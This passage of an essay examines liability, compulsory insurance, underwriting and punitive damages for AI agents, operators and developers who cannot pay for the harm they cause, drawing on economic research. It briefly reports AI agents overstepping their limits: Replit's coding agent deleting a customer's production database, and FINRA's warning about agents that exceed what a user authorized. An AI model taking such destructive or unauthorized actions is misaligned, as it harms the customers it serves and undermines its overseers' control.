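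Theft is harder to deter because the parent may share the proceeds. If 60 percent of thefts lead to liability, a group that steals $100,000 and repays it only when held liable still gains $40,000 on average. To deter theft, the parent would have to owe more than the client lost.

A regulator that fines a business after an accident has to decide whom to fine. According to an older result in economics, it makes no difference how the regulator divides the fine between a principal, who owns the business, and a contractor who runs it. If the principal has to make sure that the contractor can pay, the principal takes the whole fine into account however the regulator divides it. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that the division does matter when the contractor may be unable to pay and the principal has no duty to make up the difference. Suppose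 the fine is $100,000 and the contractor owns $20,000:

| Contractor's share of the fine | Contractor pays | Principal pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Half | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The principal cares about the total fines that it and the contractor expect to pay, because it has to compensate the contractor for the contractor's share. It will therefore demand the most care when the regulator fines the principal alone, which is what Pommey recommends. For an AI agent, this would mean fining the rich parent company and not the shell company that runs the agent.

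Pommey's recommendation has limits, partly because he assumes that the regulator wants as few accidents as possible, whatever the precautions cost. A principal that faces the whole fine may abandon a worthwhile business. If the principal can't pay the whole fine either, the regulator may collect more by fining both parties. If the business is two partners with limited means, Pommey finds that the regulator should split the fine almost equally. Otherwise the partners can arrange for whoever faces the smaller fine to receive any money left after an accident.

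Firms may also choose contractors with few assets on purpose. Pommey cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) that large firms preferred to buy inputs from small firms with few assets when those inputs were dangerous to make. A rich company could likewise hire an anonymous operator to run a risky agent, and a rule that holds only the operator liable would reward it for doing so.

The developer of the underlying model is another possible payer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reviews research finding that developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else. Operators can help, but they have less influence as models become more autonomous or as developers come to know much more about the models than operators do.

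Developers limit this liability in their contracts. Hua and colleagues, who designed verifiable agent insurance, report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, an operator that pays a developer $200 a month could claim at most $2,400 of a $100,000 loss. The contract generally doesn't bind outsiders who never agreed to it, but a customer who wants more than the cap may have to rely on the developer's goodwill or concern for its reputation. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, which Hua and colleagues note was voluntary.

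### When making a lender liable backfires

Making lenders liable for a borrower's accidents can make the borrower less careful when lenders cannot observe how careful it is (Pitchford 1995), even though lenders have money to pay for the harm and a reason to prevent it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) describes two opposing effects in Pitchford's model. The lender may persuade the owners to put more of their own money into the firm, which gives the firm more to lose and makes it more careful. But the lender also charges for its liability, which leaves the firm with less to lose. Pitchford therefore concluded that lenders should generally be liable for only part of the harm.

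The second effect can be substantial. Suppose an operator has $20,000 in assets, all within a victim's reach, and could cause a $100,000 accident. If its lender must pay whatever the operator cannot, the lender has to charge about $6,300 to break even, which leaves the operator with only $13,700 to lose. Victims receive full compensation, but the operator cuts its spending on care from about $1,390 to about $1,010, and the risk of an accident rises from 5 percent to 7.3 percent.

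If the lender could check the precautions, it could make full care a condition of the loan, and the risk would fall to 1 percent. Escrow also helps if the operator pays the lender with money victims could not have reached, because the whole stake then remains at risk.

Lenders and parent companies may also protect themselves by reducing their own capital, which limits what victims can collect. Shavell cites Boyd and Ingberman (1997), who warned that a party liable for somebody else's accidents may do this.

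### Requiring assets or insurance

Governments can bar people from dangerous activities unless they have enough assets or insurance. Shavell's 2005 article compares a minimum asset requirement with a rule that lets people make up any shortfall by buying liability insurance.

One of his examples, scaled up to a harm of $100,000, shows the main drawback of asset requirements. An activity has a 10 percent chance of causing this harm however careful people are, so it should go ahead only if it is worth more than $10,000 to the person doing it. It is worth $5,000 to two thirds of people and $15,000 to the rest. Anyone with less than $50,000 expects to pay less than $5,000 in damages, so without an asset requirement all of these people take part.

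An asset requirement of $50,000 keeps out the people who should not take part, but it also keeps out people with less than $50,000 who would gain $15,000 from the activity and do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance for the full harm works better in this example. The premium is $10,000, so people who would gain only $5,000 stay away, and anyone else who can afford the premium can take part.

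Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. A requirement equal to the harm excludes people who can pay for nearly all of it. These people have almost the right incentives, so letting them in does little damage and allows some worthwhile activity. The same reasoning counts against requiring every operator that handles $100,000 to stake the full amount, since this would exclude honest operators with $95,000.

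Insurance can also make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100 in expected damages. With $500,000 of coverage and a premium that reflects the risk, the same precaution reduces the premium by $500. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement.

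If insurers cannot observe care, the premium is the same whether or not the policyholder is careful. Another of Shavell's examples shows how this can make an insurance requirement worse than an asset requirement. A precaution that costs $2,490 lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 15 to 10 percent. Somebody with $50,000 to lose takes it, because it saves them $2,500 in expected damages. But if they have to spend about $3,660 of that on insurance, they have only $46,340 left to lose, and the precaution saves them $2,317, so it is no longer worth taking. Shavell chose the figures to prove that this could happen, so they are a poor guide to how often it does.

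Whether an insurer can observe the operator's care is therefore crucial for AI agents. Some precautions should be easier to check than a driver's attention. An insurer could confirm that a wallet delays withdrawals or that an agent has no access to the customer database. The insurer would have much more trouble telling whether the operator had tested the agent properly or would notice if the agent began to behave strangely.

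Compulsory cover is also easier to justify when the victims are strangers to the firm than when they are its customers. Shavell points out that customers who know about a risk of harm can take it into account before they buy. The client in the running example can demand a larger stake or hire somebody else, but the people on a leaked customer list never had that choice. Shavell thinks better incentives are a stronger justification than compensation, because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. He cites a survey of American tort costs in which victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid.

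### Compulsory insurance for Texas oil drillers

Oil and gas drilling provides some of the best evidence on whether compulsory insurance changes firms' behavior. In 2001, Texas began requiring drilling firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the effects.

The new rule should have affected small drillers most, because they could escape the cost of the damage they caused through bankruptcy, while large drillers could already pay for most of theirs. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, insurers set premiums based on each firm's safety record and ability to pay environmental costs. This gave small firms a new reason to follow the rules.

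Boomhower's results fit this prediction. After the requirement took effect in June 2001, violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. The timing and the contrast with large firms make the insurance rule the most likely explanation, although an industry-wide change, such as a shift in the oil price, could in principle have affected small firms differently.

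Better practices explain only part of the improvement. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger firms with better records made up for most of the lost production. Some expensive production ended altogether, although Boomhower suggests that its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

Shavell warned that financial requirements could exclude poor but harmless firms. But in Texas, the firms that left seem to have been mainly the harmful ones, probably because insurers looked at each firm's record as well as its wealth. A fixed stake, by contrast, requires an honest operator and a reckless one to lock up the same $20,000, and the honest one may give up first if its profits are smaller.

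This success would be harder to copy with AI agents, because insurers that judge firms by their records may have few records to use. A driller might have years of inspections behind it, but an operator could have started last month, and an update could change how its agent behaves overnight.

An owner can also avoid liability by transferring a dangerous asset to a poorer owner. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially those that bring in little revenue. These low-revenue wells are particularly likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells produce about as much as others in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them (seal them to prevent leaks). Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's digest of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life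 Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

Agents are much easier to transfer than oil wells. An owner that suspects its agent has leaked a customer list could sell the agent to a shell company before anyone files a claim. To prevent this, the law or the contract could keep the seller liable for everything the agent did before the sale and require the buyer to provide its own stake or insurance before the agent starts work again.

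### Underwriting an agent's work

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues present in *Quantifying Trust* (April 2026), adds an underwriter to the usual escrow. The underwriter's cover is optional and applies only to jobs that involve funds, such as trading, not to fee-only jobs, such as writing a report. If the client declines the premium or the operator refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if the client signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

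The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter, but Hua and colleagues tested it with a simple formula. The underwriter estimates the chance r that the job will fail and lose the client's money, M. It requires the operator to post collateral of kM, where

k = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(r − m))).

The fraction k rises from near 0 to near 1 as the estimated risk increases. It equals one half when r equals m, and a larger s makes the rise steeper. The client pays a premium of

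r(1 − k)M(1 + λ),

which is the underwriter's expected payout plus a margin λ. The following table applies the formula to the $100,000 trading account, with m at 20 percent, s at 10 and no margin:

| Estimated chance of failure | Operator's collateral | Client's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13,000 | $870 |
| 5% | $18,200 | $4,100 |
| 15% | $37,800 | $9,300 |
| 40% | $88,100 | $4,800 |

The premium is lower at 40 percent than at 15 percent because the operator's collateral covers most of the loss. Even at 5 percent, the client pays about four times the operator's $1,000 fee, and more than half of what the client would earn from an account returning 8 percent.

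Small errors in estimating the risk are expensive. Suppose an operator's true risk is 1 percent, but the underwriter wrongly classifies a tenth of safe jobs as dangerous. Under the formula, the underwriter's estimate rises to 10.9 percent. The operator must post $28,700 instead of $13,000, and the premium rises from $870 to about $7,800, so a good operator would probably lose the job.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. They assumed that 90 percent of operators would post a very small amount of collateral, but only 10 percent would post the full value of the client's money. When an operator refused, half of the clients went ahead without cover.

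With accurate risk estimates and no margin, clients insured 44.6 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. When the underwriter doubled the premium, clients insured only 12.6 percent of jobs and their losses fell by only 24 percent. With a 10 percent margin, the underwriter ended with a surplus of 3,419. Hua and colleagues sensibly conclude that an underwriter needs some margin to survive. A fair premium only breaks even on average, so an underwriter without reserves can fail after a little bad luck.

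The reduction in losses overstates clients' gain because the simulation does not count premiums as losses. With no margin, premiums equal the underwriter's payouts on average. Clients as a group therefore save only what they recover from the operators' collateral and any losses they avoid because a job never takes place.

The simulation also provides little evidence about whether underwriting makes agents safer, because each operator's failure rate was fixed regardless of whether it posted collateral. When the underwriter's estimates were accurate, the number of failures fell by 12 to 23 percent because the collateral requirement stopped some jobs from going ahead. A better test would let operators spend money on precautions and measure whether underwriting made them spend more.

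An underwriter can also look successful while heading for bankruptcy. In the most extreme case, the underwriter recognized none of the risk and charged nothing for cover. Clients then insured 82 percent of jobs, and the underwriter finished with a deficit of 67,483. It would by then be unable to pay claims, so a client should check an underwriter's reserves as well as its price.

Hua and colleagues did not base their failure rates on real agents, and they regard measuring risk as the main obstacle to the scheme. Chandler Fang, who founded T54 Labs and helped design the standard, said that the financial system can currently only pass liability for an agent's transactions back to a person (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Lichtenberg also notes that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned firms to watch for agents that exceed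 what a user authorized.

### Insuring against a catastrophe

An underwriter that can price a currency trade may not know how to price an accident that shuts down a power grid. Insurance for such accidents could make developers less careful, since the insurer would pay. It could instead make them more careful if insurers inspected their work, charged more for dangerous systems and refused to cover the worst.

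Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the second effect is most likely to outweigh the first for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers. Customers put little pressure on firms to prevent such accidents, and people are especially bad at judging these risks. Insurance could therefore correct a larger mistake here than it could for a faulty product that customers would soon stop buying.

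Trout doesn't expect this to happen without legislation. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Critics of regulation by insurance have also found insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few major AI developers. A single specialized insurer would cover them, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because they would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a law, but he says it did not fund the research.

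His 2024 paper uses the nuclear power industry as a model and proposes that AI developers have strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to pay even if they were not at fault, but only up to a ceiling, and victims could not sue anyone else. They would also have to carry insurance for this liability.

Bankruptcy already limits a developer's liability to what it owns, so a legal ceiling above that amount need not favor developers. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Without insurance, its expected liability is $10 million a year. If the law capped liability at $200 billion and required insurance up to that amount, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. The developer would then have 20 times as much reason to reduce the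 risk, if the insurer noticed any reduction and lowered the premium to match. The full expected harm is $1 billion a year, so even this premium would cover only a fifth of it.

Trout argues that a ceiling much higher than $200 billion would probably not lead developers to take more care, and would only make them do less. But doing less may be what is needed. For example, a $200 million premium will not stop a developer from releasing a system that is worth $500 million a year to it but causes $1 billion a year in expected harm.

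Making one party exclusively liable has a similar drawback. It reduces legal expenses and lets insurers concentrate their money on a single policy, but an operator who gives an agent careless instructions would owe victims nothing. Trout would presumably reply that operators have little control over very autonomous systems. That argument is less convincing when the operator could have refused to give the agent access to a power grid.

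The nuclear precedent is more encouraging about inspections. Insurers pool their money to cover American nuclear plants, so they don't compete for this business and have no reason to keep safety research secret. Their engineers inspect plants regularly and share their recommendations. The utilities also have a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. In one case, the institute told a utility's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored its warnings, and two senior executives lost their jobs as a result.

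AI developers may be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A plant stays in one place and its design changes slowly, while a developer may release several new models a year. Trout expects insurers to estimate the risk by modeling how an accident could happen, because there won't be enough past accidents to learn from. Insurers have done this for nuclear plants, which are well understood, but that gives less assurance that they can do it for AI systems that surprise their own developers.

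In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach for harms too large for anyone to pay for in full. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, after near misses. Suppose that for every $1 trillion catastrophe there are 100 near misses that each cause $10 million of damage. If courts add $10 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, the developer pays $1 trillion in total for the near misses and has a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

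Awarding damages for near misses is attractive because a court might have nobody left to sue after a true catastrophe. But a developer with $5 billion could not pay $10 billion in damages for a near miss, so it would be judgment-proof there too. The court would also need to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If it assumed 1,000 when the true number was 100, the damages for each near miss would be a tenth of what they should be. Developers would have a strong incentive to hide near misses, and some catastrophes might come without any warning.

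### Harms that nobody could pay for

Insurers and governments have limited resources too. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $100,000 each, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a full loss. The insurer expects $1 million in claims. With $1.1 million in premiums and $5 million in reserve, it looks very safe as long as the agents fail independently. But if they all run on the same model and one faulty update makes every agent fail, claims come to $100 million and clients receive about six cents on the dollar.

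Such an insurer is judgment-proof in the same way as the operators it covers. It loses $6.1 million whether the claims are $10 million or $100 million, so it has too little reason to spend on preventing the larger disaster. It may even prefer to ignore the risk, because charging for it would drive clients to a cheaper rival. A regulator could require more capital, but capital costs money, so premiums would rise.

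A government can pay much more, though some harms would exceed even its resources. Trout suggests state reinsurance or indemnities for risks that private insurers cannot cover. This helps victims, but developers who expect the government to pay for a catastrophe have less to lose from causing one, unless the government charges them for the risk in advance. To set that charge, it would have to estimate the risk as an insurer does, but without competitors whose prices could reveal a mistake.

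Safety rules that apply before an accident have to provide most of the protection against harms on this scale. Shavell lists direct regulation and criminal penalties among the alternatives to insurance, and Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. He expects the two to complement each other, because insurers would pay for research into risks and safer designs that regulators could then make compulsory.

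Safety rules enforced only by fines can also run into the judgment-proof problem. A regulator therefore needs powers that work against a party with no money, such as refusing a license, keeping an agent offline until it passes its tests, or prosecuting the people in charge. These powers are most useful before the agent starts work, while the regulator can still reach both the agent and whoever runs it.
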